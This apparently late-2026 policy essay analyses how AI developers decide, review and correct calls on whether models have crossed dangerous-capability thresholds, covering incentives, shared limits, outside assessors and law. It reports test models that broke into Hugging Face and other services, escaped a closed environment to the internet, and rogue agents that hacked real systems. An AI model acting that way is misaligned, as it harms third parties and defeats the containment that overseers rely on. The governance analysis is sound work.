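The cost rule assumes that whoever decides cares about everybody's losses. If a missed crossing does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the safeguards should go on once a crossing is more than 2 percent likely. But a company pays nearly the whole cost of its own false alarms and only part of the harm from a missed crossing. If *b* is the share of that harm that the company bears, its private bar is

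*p* > *F*/(*F* + *bM*)

With *M* at 50 times *F* and *b* at one tenth, the bar is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. A company could follow this rule carefully and honestly and still leave the safeguards off a model with a 15 percent chance of having crossed the threshold.

Competition raises the company's bar further. When an unnecessary delay drives customers to a competitor, the company loses their business but the competitor gains most of it, so the loss hardly counts in society's *F*. If losing these customers doubles the company's own cost of a false alarm, its bar rises to 2/(2 + 5), or 29 percent.

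| Share of the harm that the company bears | Bar without lost customers | Bar if lost customers double the cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 4% |
| One tenth | 17% | 29% |
| One hundredth | 67% | 80% |

Nobody has measured these shares. Lawsuits might ruin a developer whose model caused a disaster, which would raise its share. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its share of the losses from the very largest disasters must be small.

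By the same arithmetic, a decision desk can end up with too loose a standard. If a wrong call is 199 times as harmful as waiting, the desk should be 99.5 percent sure before it makes a call. But if the desk bears all the harm from waiting, because its viewers change channels, and only a tenth of the harm from a wrong call, it will settle for 19.9/20.9, or about 95 percent.

Declaring a model dangerous can also be good for business, because it implies that the model is powerful. On September 11, 2026, about a week after Astra's release, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its computing capacity. OpenAI's warnings about the model hadn't scared customers away, though that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. Caution may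 also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it did not pause.

Publicity was probably a side benefit of OpenAI's announcement at most, because the announcement came with expensive monitoring and paused research. A company that mainly wanted publicity would probably have avoided those burdens.

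### The delays that companies accepted

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also chose not to charge customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI began a broader pause on September 20, after a model in a closed test environment had reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the top models with tools.

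Anthropic took longer to slow down. Axios noted that the company had called for a global pause in AI development in June. On August 14 it argued that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by September 2 the company had paused some training after rogue agents carried out hacks.

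These delays show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. But most of the delays followed break-ins by the companies' own models, and only part of OpenAI's August slowdown followed from the call on Astra. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An incident like that threatens the developer directly, through lawsuits, angry partners and the risk that its own systems will be hacked next. The private cost rule predicts that a company will act quickly in such a case. It predicts that the company will do much less when the likely victims are strangers and nothing has happened yet, which is the usual situation when a company has to make a threshold call.

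There is little evidence that competition has changed a particular threshold call. No adviser at an AI company is publicly known to have given an account like that of the ABC analysts who thought it was too early to call Florida. The public evidence is circumstantial. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in the summer of 2026, and Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' safety efforts would depend partly on market pressures. Yet OpenAI made its most costly call, on Astra, during those preparations.

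A share sale can encourage a company to disclose that it has crossed a threshold, because investors may sue if its prospectus leaves out important facts. Competition would have discouraged Anthropic from disclosing in November that it had met its research-automation threshold. Securities law may have prompted the disclosure, although Anthropic has not given that as its reason.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

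Competition has a more visible effect on the frameworks themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

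There is a reasonable argument for this. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, blocking the same help elsewhere protects few people and drives customers to the unprotected one. The argument is weaker if OpenAI has many more users than the rival, or a better model. Having stronger safeguards than the rival is also a low standard when the rival has none.

The clause also requires OpenAI to judge whether a competitor's model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI loses by declaring its own model High, but it could save money by declaring a competitor's model High. It would also have less evidence, since it can test only the version the competitor sells and has no helpful-only version to compare it with. A fair rule would require at least as much proof for a competitor's model as for OpenAI's own, and would let the competitor respond.

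Anthropic gives a fuller account of its reasons for tying commitments to competitors. It calls the situation a collective action problem: the total risk depends on every developer, so if one stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its 2026 policy therefore describes three situations, two of which can oblige it to delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
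- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay.

"Highly capable" here means past the research-automation threshold. Suppose that Anthropic, another careful company, and a careless one all have such models. Anthropic has no lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The careless company lacks strong protections, so the second does not apply either. The policy is weakest in the race that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

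Both policies make the consequences of a crossing depend on competitors, though neither explicitly encourages a company to overlook one. The people deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore know that a rival's conduct could make their decision much more or less burdensome for the company.

### Thresholds shared among companies

A threshold that binds every leading developer would remove the penalty for being the first to declare a crossing. In the example above, it would lower a company's bar from 29 percent back to 17 percent, because customers couldn't switch to a less restricted competitor. The bar would not fall to 2 percent, because each company would still bear only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing.

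OpenAI proposed something of this kind in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Pachocki expects new and unknown capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If that is a natural logarithm, such a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about one half (*e*<sup>−0.69</sup>).

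A threshold based on log-loss, a measure of prediction error, is attractive because a company cannot easily argue about the meaning of a number. But two companies' numbers may not be comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 700. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, where lower is better. The other splits it into 1,400 and scores 0.50, so it appears far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. The companies would also need to test on the same text, which somebody would have to keep secret so that no model could train on it.

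A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after this first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, mainly because of later training and its ability to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Mowshowitz still supports publishing the figures, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

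Anthropic replied on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called the underlying measure an excellent research tool, but wrote that it had drawbacks as a basis for a limit and that a complete system would have to make up for them. That seems right, because a perplexity score doesn't measure whether a model can build a weapon or break into a power grid. It would work best as an alert threshold that companies use to decide when to examine a model more closely.

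OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, extends the idea to a series of thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass the check. It argued that a developer that holds back alone may fall behind competitors, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

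The companies have made some looser joint promises. All the leading developers signed a letter about "pacing the frontier", according to Axios. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, criticized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting that September, although Siddiqui noted that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach.

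If companies share a threshold based on one measure and that measure is wrong, they will all be wrong together, and their matching results will look like confirmation. A shared threshold also leaves open who decides that a company has crossed it. If each company decides for itself, a careless one can stay in the agreement and never report a crossing.

### Independent evidence, review and decisions

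Companies often describe outside involvement as "independent", which can refer to the evidence, the review or the decision. Evidence is independent if outsiders run their own tests with their own questions and tools. Review is independent if outsiders can examine the company's evidence and publish their disagreements. A decision is independent if someone who gains nothing from the release decides the model's status. In the 2000 US presidential election, the AP had its own vote count and its own decision-maker, so it could leave Florida uncalled whatever the system it shared with the television networks showed.

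OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints, has none of the three. The Board is further removed from management, but it depends mainly on evidence management provides.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's policy excludes organizations with a financial stake in the company, individual reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, and teams whose survival depends on business from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic also gives the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides something important.

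Timing limits the value of such a review. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By the time reviewers comment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. The review can embarrass them or improve the next report, but it may come too late to change the current one. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished earlier, and may eventually require it.

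Outside testers provide evidence. Irregular found no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, a result that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. The UK AI Security Institute can run its own tests, but it depends on companies for access and cannot block a release. In the United States, companies go through a voluntary federal review. The government had not published details of that review by August 2026, according to Axios.

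In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that build tools for examining models, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

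| Arrangement | Evidence | Review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's | Internal | Advises only |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's | Can order an outside one | Approval needed only if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Irregular | Its own tests | Limited | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests | Limited | None |
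| METR inside Anthropic | Access much like an employee's | Publishes, with narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access within an agreed scope | Publish, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None |

An outsider who reads only the finished report cannot know which tests the company ran and left out. An assessor embedded in the company can notice an unexplained failed run or hear from a tester who disagrees with the conclusion, but how useful this is depends on the terms of the assessment. If the agreed scope covers a model's honesty but not its hacking ability, the assessor cannot say much about a cyber threshold. A report held until after the release can't affect it. Companies should therefore publish the scope, count the days of any delay they request, and let the assessor say whether a redaction removed something that would change a reader's conclusion. Anthropic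 already asks its formal reviewers to comment on redactions in this way.

METR works inside both companies, which helps it compare them. But one small organization's blind spots could then affect both companies' decisions, much as the Voter News Service's blind spots affected the networks' election calls. OpenAI's choice of four assessors reduces that danger only if they examine the same questions in different ways.

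### Two disputes at OpenAI

Two arguments at OpenAI in 2026 were about the people who produce and share this evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had closed its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly called this streamlining before its share sale.

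OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, and Constantin's outlet acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both sides describe specialists in separate areas, but they disagree on whether those specialists still make up a team. Constantin argues that no single team now looks across all the areas, while OpenAI's answer suggests that Jain's does. For threshold calls, it matters whether anyone below the top executives has the time and authority to compare standards across areas, so that "cannot rule out" means the same in biology as in cybersecurity. Several senior safety staff had also left that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety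 systems. But about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing for Astra, so the change did not prevent a cautious call.

The other dispute is about talking to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals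 might have made other staff afraid to disagree openly.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which would help attackers, and a safety researcher can mishandle them like anyone else. But an outside evaluator depends on staff to explain what a test missed. If those staff think they could be fired for speaking frankly, the evaluator will get only guarded answers, whatever its contract allows. Five weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Written rules on what staff may tell the assessors, and a person outside management to settle doubtful cases, would protect both the company's secrets and the staff.

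### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all let the company decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. Their laws mostly require companies to write down how they make that decision, follow what they have written, and tell the authorities about some of the results.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, whether they use outside assessors, and how they review the evidence before a release or extensive internal use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. They break the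 law if they don't follow their own framework or make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 makes an exception for statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company does not break this rule merely because a call turns out wrong. It is at risk if its evidence did not support the call, which makes the written record of the decision important. However, a precise framework is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives lawyers a reason to prefer words like "significant" and "meaningful".

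New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. That office could develop the expertise to question a company's decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the law doesn't give it the job of making those decisions.

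The EU comes closest to an outside check. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, asks them to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, hold back a model that exceeds it, report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The company still makes the decision, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines.

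The fines are small compared with the harm at stake. In the earlier example, a false alarm costs $200 million and a missed crossing does $10 billion of harm, of which the company bears $1 billion. Lowering the company's bar from 17 percent to 2 percent would take another $9 billion in expected penalties for a missed crossing. If the authorities discovered only one in five missed crossings, each fine would have to be $45 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which barely lowers the bar. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. That would lower the bar to about 7 percent if every missed crossing led to the full fine. But none of these laws punishes a missed crossing as such.

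SB 53 also protects staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a company's contract with its assessors needs to protect staff who report to them.

### Should somebody else decide?

OpenAI now argues for more outside control. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane proposes that governments develop common measures and set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also argues for common measurements across countries.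 Anthropic's policy goes further and describes the best long-term arrangement as probably one in which third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

If the law set official danger levels, a company could no longer write a threshold, interpret its wording and benefit from the interpretation. Better testing can't remove that conflict of interest. Two companies with equally dangerous models would also be classified the same way. But companies have had to retire some tests within months because models did too well on them, and few legislatures can rewrite a law that fast. It would be more workable for the law to define the harm and for a specialist agency to choose the tests and cutoff scores.

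Lehane describes two bills that California's legislature had passed by September 2026. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations as qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI endorsed both, and says that it had not previously supported some of the bills on its list. It wants national requirements to cover only the few best-funded laboratories. The greatest dangers are probably there, but a company that helps design the rules for its own industry has an obvious interest in what they require.

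Speed is the strongest reason to leave the first decision with the company. OpenAI took only a day to announce its provisional decision on Astra. An outside body would have needed access to the model, staff cleared to see the evidence and time to repeat the tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra before the model's release, and the UK AI Security Institute could not finish all its tests. If either had been solely responsible for the decision, Astra might have spent weeks with no extra controls or reached customers after a rushed approval.

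Expertise is scarcer outside the companies, too. The people who know best how to draw out a model's abilities usually work for its developer, which can pay them more than a government or nonprofit can. An outside body can hire some of them, but then many of its staff will have friends, and possibly future jobs, at the companies they judge.

Economists call the result capture, meaning that a regulator gradually adopts the outlook of the industry it regulates. Resident examiners are especially prone to it because they need the developer's cooperation every day. Rotating them between companies would help, as would paying them from a common fund instead of letting each developer choose and pay its own. Even without industry influence, a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or wants a model's hacking ability for itself, may be no more willing than the developer to accept that the model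 is too dangerous.

These drawbacks weigh heavily against giving an outside body sole control, but the company and the outsider do not need equal powers. The company could immediately declare on its own that a model has crossed the threshold, or that it cannot rule out a crossing, but it would need the outsider's agreement to rule one out. Suppose that either of them, deciding alone, would miss 30 percent of crossings and raise a false alarm for 15 percent of harmless models. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree before ruling out a crossing would reduce misses to 9 percent and increase false alarms to about 28 percent. If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and a missed crossing a loss of 50*F*, the expected loss for a model with a 20 percent chance of having crossed would fall from 3.1*F* to 1.1*F*.

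The gain disappears if the outsider only reads the company's evidence and repeats its mistakes. An outsider with a veto therefore needs to run some tests of its own, at least for the threshold where the company's case is weakest. The expense is hard to justify for every small update, so the requirement could apply only when a model reaches an alert threshold or the company wants to remove existing safeguards.

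The outsider also needs a deadline, or it could block a release by doing nothing. If it has not answered within, say, 30 days, the company could release the model with the full safeguards on, provided those safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed the threshold. If they are not, the release should wait. A company that disagrees with a refusal could appeal to a regulator, with both sides' reasons published except for details that would help an attacker.

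## Correcting and withdrawing a call

A developer may learn that a threshold call it has announced was wrong. If it declared a crossing, it can wait for strong evidence that the model is below the threshold before lowering the call and removing safeguards. If it ruled out a crossing and new evidence casts doubt on that, it has to reopen the call quickly and may have to add safeguards.

### Why reopening takes less evidence than lowering

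If a missed crossing does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, safeguards are justified whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 2 percent. The same figure applies to making a call and to withdrawing one, but it takes much less evidence to raise the probability above 2 percent than to bring it back below.

In the earlier example, a model starts with a 20 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, and two independent clean results reduce that to 0.3 percent, so the developer can leave the safeguards off. If a third test flags the model, the chance rises to 2.03 percent, just over the bar, so that one result is enough to bring the safeguards back. If the first test flags the model instead, the chance rises to 60 percent, and two clean results then lower it to the same 2.03 percent. The developer needs a third clean result before it can remove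 the safeguards.

Delay also does more harm when a company has wrongly cleared a model than when it has raised a false alarm. If missing safeguards do 50 times as much harm each week as unnecessary ones, leaving a mistaken clearance in place for one week is as bad as leaving a false alarm in place for 50. A company with reason to reopen a clearance should therefore apply the safeguards before it investigates, but it can wait for a laboratory trial or an outside review before lowering a call.

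Most complaints a company hears will be about safeguards it has applied, so it needs rules that require it to look for calls it should reopen.

Reopening a call also does little good if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy without the safeguards, and the developer can only warn people. The developer should therefore require stronger evidence before ruling out a crossing for such a model.

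### No known reversals

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly reversed a firm threshold call in either direction.

Google DeepMind came closest to lowering an earlier call when it placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think below its critical level for weapons, but until then it had said only that it could not rule out a crossing. OpenAI also settled an open question, rather than reversing an earlier call, when it declared that Astra had crossed the cyber threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing the extra protections from Claude Opus 4 but does not appear to have used it. Its November 2026 disclosure on research automation was not a reversal either, because it concerned the company's overall progress and not a model that Anthropic had already cleared.

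The lack of reversals is weak evidence that the calls were right. If companies had made 30 firm calls, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 were right would be about 55 percent. But companies have little reason to retest an old model once they have released a better one, so an error could easily go unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face incident as a rating question

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In its disclosure of July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, which it later described as a research prototype never intended for release. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

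| Model | Took part | Cyber rating before the incident | Cyber rating afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | High | High, restated on August 7 |
| Unnamed research prototype | Yes | None published | None published |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None published | "Cannot rule out" Critical on August 7, Critical on September 1 |

Several outside specialists thought that OpenAI had already missed a crossing. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading". But he thought OpenAI could disagree, because the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a model to take control of the core of an operating system. Astra later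 gained full control of an operating system in OpenAI's tests, but nobody has publicly reported that the July models did. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the July models were Critical.

OpenAI's account gives the specialists some support. The company called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it showed that advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". That description is close to the second route to Critical, a novel attack that starts from only a high-level goal. The models' goal was to solve the test, and they attacked Hugging Face on their own. Whether Hugging Face was "hardened" is debatable, as it was with Astra's targets. The incident doesn't prove that either model was Critical, but with a bar anywhere near 2 percent, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out that the prototype had crossed the threshold.

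The case against Sol's rating is weaker. OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models without saying what each had done, and Sol did far worse than Astra in later hacking tests. High may well be the right rating. But when OpenAI repeated it on August 7, it said only that it had assessed its earlier models as High, not whether anyone had reviewed Sol's rating since the incident.

OpenAI has publicly accepted that it misjudged one of the models. According to Constantin's paraphrase of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki added, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected". OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large training runs and internal use of its leading models, and had left out some other work with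 tools. The two accounts are compatible, but it is unclear from either whether the company had also rated the model too low.

The error may have been avoidable. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect attacks like this one. If so, to avoid underestimating its models, OpenAI needed a rule requiring someone to act on the results it already had, rather than a new kind of test.

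On July 28, OpenAI promised to review the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the Board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework after it finished investigating. It has not announced a new rating for either model. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not publicly raised any earlier model to Critical by then.

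OpenAI did correct its safeguards. It extended its monitoring, deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Based on later tests, OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about the version of Sol that customers used, but the rating concerns what a model can do without those safeguards.

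A rating for the prototype would still matter even though nobody can use it now. If the prototype was Critical, the company ran it without protections that OpenAI's framework requires during development, and its testing failed to detect that the prototype was Critical.

### What OpenAI corrects now

The change log in Astra's system card is a small working example of public correction. OpenAI made six entries in the four weeks after release:

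- On September 9 it added limitations to its account of how well Astra follows instructions and respects restrictions.
- The same day it rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded, added examples and removed a chart "to reduce confusion".
- On September 22 it corrected the scores from the misconfigured health tests.
- It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.
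- Two other entries, on September 22 and 29, added appendices about new products.

None of these entries changes the Critical rating. Each has a date, and they mostly explain what OpenAI changed, which is more than many companies offer. But the entry on the health tests gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader with only the current card cannot tell how large the error was. Removing the chart creates a similar problem for anyone who relied on it. OpenAI could fix both problems by keeping the earlier versions online.

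Figures for older models can also change without a correction. OpenAI warns that the comparison scores in Astra's card may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. This is sensible for comparing current products, but if an old model's score rises above an indicative score it was once below, somebody should check whether its rating still holds. Such a change is easy to miss in a comparison column.

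OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, comes closer to a procedure for reopening a call. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples include further training, riskier uses and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

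The procedure has gaps. OpenAI sets no deadline for the reassessment that follows an incident. At the six-month check, it doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, although customers may keep using the old one. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the danger comes from a model getting around oversight. The prototype's escape might qualify, but the rule for reopening calls should make clear whether it does.

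### How other fields withdraw a finding

News desks call elections quickly and withdraw those calls quickly, as the networks did twice in Florida in 2000, accepting an occasional public error in exchange for speed. This works because the vote count soon exposes a mistake, and because a desk can withdraw a call in one sentence without first explaining what went wrong. AI companies could also withdraw a call before explaining the error, but they can't rely on anything like a vote count to expose their mistakes.

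The committee that dates American recessions instead waits until it is confident that it won't have to revise a date. Its members are economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit. They have taken between about 4 and 21 months to announce each turning point, and have not changed a date since the committee began work in 1978. But their announcements come too late to guide anyone. The committee announced on December 1, 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate from 4.25 percent to 1 percent.

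The delay did little harm because the Federal Reserve did not need the committee's permission to act. But a company might not add safeguards until it has made a threshold call. Waiting as long as the committee did therefore makes sense for a company that has already applied the safeguards and is deciding whether to remove them, but would be reckless for one that is holding them back until it is sure.

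Scientific journals try to be fair to the people whose work they withdraw, and this can make them very slow. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism in 1998, and did not fully retract it until 2010. But in 2020 it retracted a study of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 within two weeks of publishing it, after the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers see all of it.

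Journals have two practices worth copying. An editor who has serious doubts but no firm conclusion can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers while the investigation continues. A company could similarly use "cannot rule out" for a model it had previously cleared. Journals also normally leave a retracted paper online, clearly marked and linked to a notice of who withdrew it and why, so readers can see both the claim and the correction.

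Many scientists treat retraction as a sign of misconduct, even though honest mistakes also lead to retractions, so authors may resist it. A company will likewise be slower to reopen a call if people take reopening as an admission of fault. Making the first step automatic would help, because the change of status would then follow from a rule and wouldn't imply fault.

### A procedure for reopening and lowering

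A company should publish the events that automatically reopen a "ruled out" call. They could be:

- an incident in which the model, or a similar one, does something that the threshold describes
- a new result above a mark that the model had stayed below
- a flaw in a test that supported the original call
- further training, new tools or wider access that might make the model notably more dangerous
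- a written objection from an outside evaluator, with evidence.

OpenAI could make a list of its own from what it already documents. When it accepts a model's risks, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold." It could publish those conditions with the system card, leaving out any that would help an attacker.

The rest of the procedure depends on the direction of the correction. The time limits below are suggestions.

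| | Reopening a "ruled out" call | Lowering a "crossed" call |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Any event on the published list | New evidence that the model is below the threshold |
| Status meanwhile | "Cannot rule out" within 72 hours | Stays "crossed" |
| Safeguards meanwhile | The company applies them at once | The company keeps them on |
| Evidence for the final decision | To clear the model again, enough to bring the probability back below the bar | Enough to bring the probability below the bar, including tests by an outsider |
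| Deadline | 30 days, then a published estimate and a new date | None |
| How safeguards come off | All at once if the event proves irrelevant, otherwise in stages | In stages, with more testing after each |

The 72 hours should run from the moment the company learns of the event. In July, OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). A 72-hour deadline that ran from the hack would have expired before OpenAI knew about it. New York's 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents could start at the same time, so that one event would trigger both the report and the change of status.

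Under these rules, OpenAI would have moved both Sol and the prototype to "cannot rule out" by July 24, three days after its disclosure, and would have had to announce a decision by about August 20. The change would have caused little disruption for the prototype, which OpenAI was already taking out of use. It would have been more disruptive for Sol, because customers were using it and might have faced new restrictions for weeks. OpenAI could have shortened that period by testing Sol alone and publishing the results.

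An event reopens a call only if it bears on a threshold. Without that limit, companies could object that incidents are now so common that their models would never leave "cannot rule out". A model that logs in with a password somebody left in public has done something worrying, but it hasn't shown that it can defeat a hardened target. The company could close such a case within the 72 hours by publishing a short explanation. Axios reported that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, so it would have to decide whether the breaches bear on its sabotage threshold.

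A correction should also be as prominent as the original call. OpenAI put Astra's Critical rating first in the summary at the top of its system card. If it withdrew that rating, it should change the summary, make a separate announcement and tell the customers and evaluators who had relied on it. The announcement should give the old status, the new one, the evidence for the change, and whether the original call was reasonable at the time.

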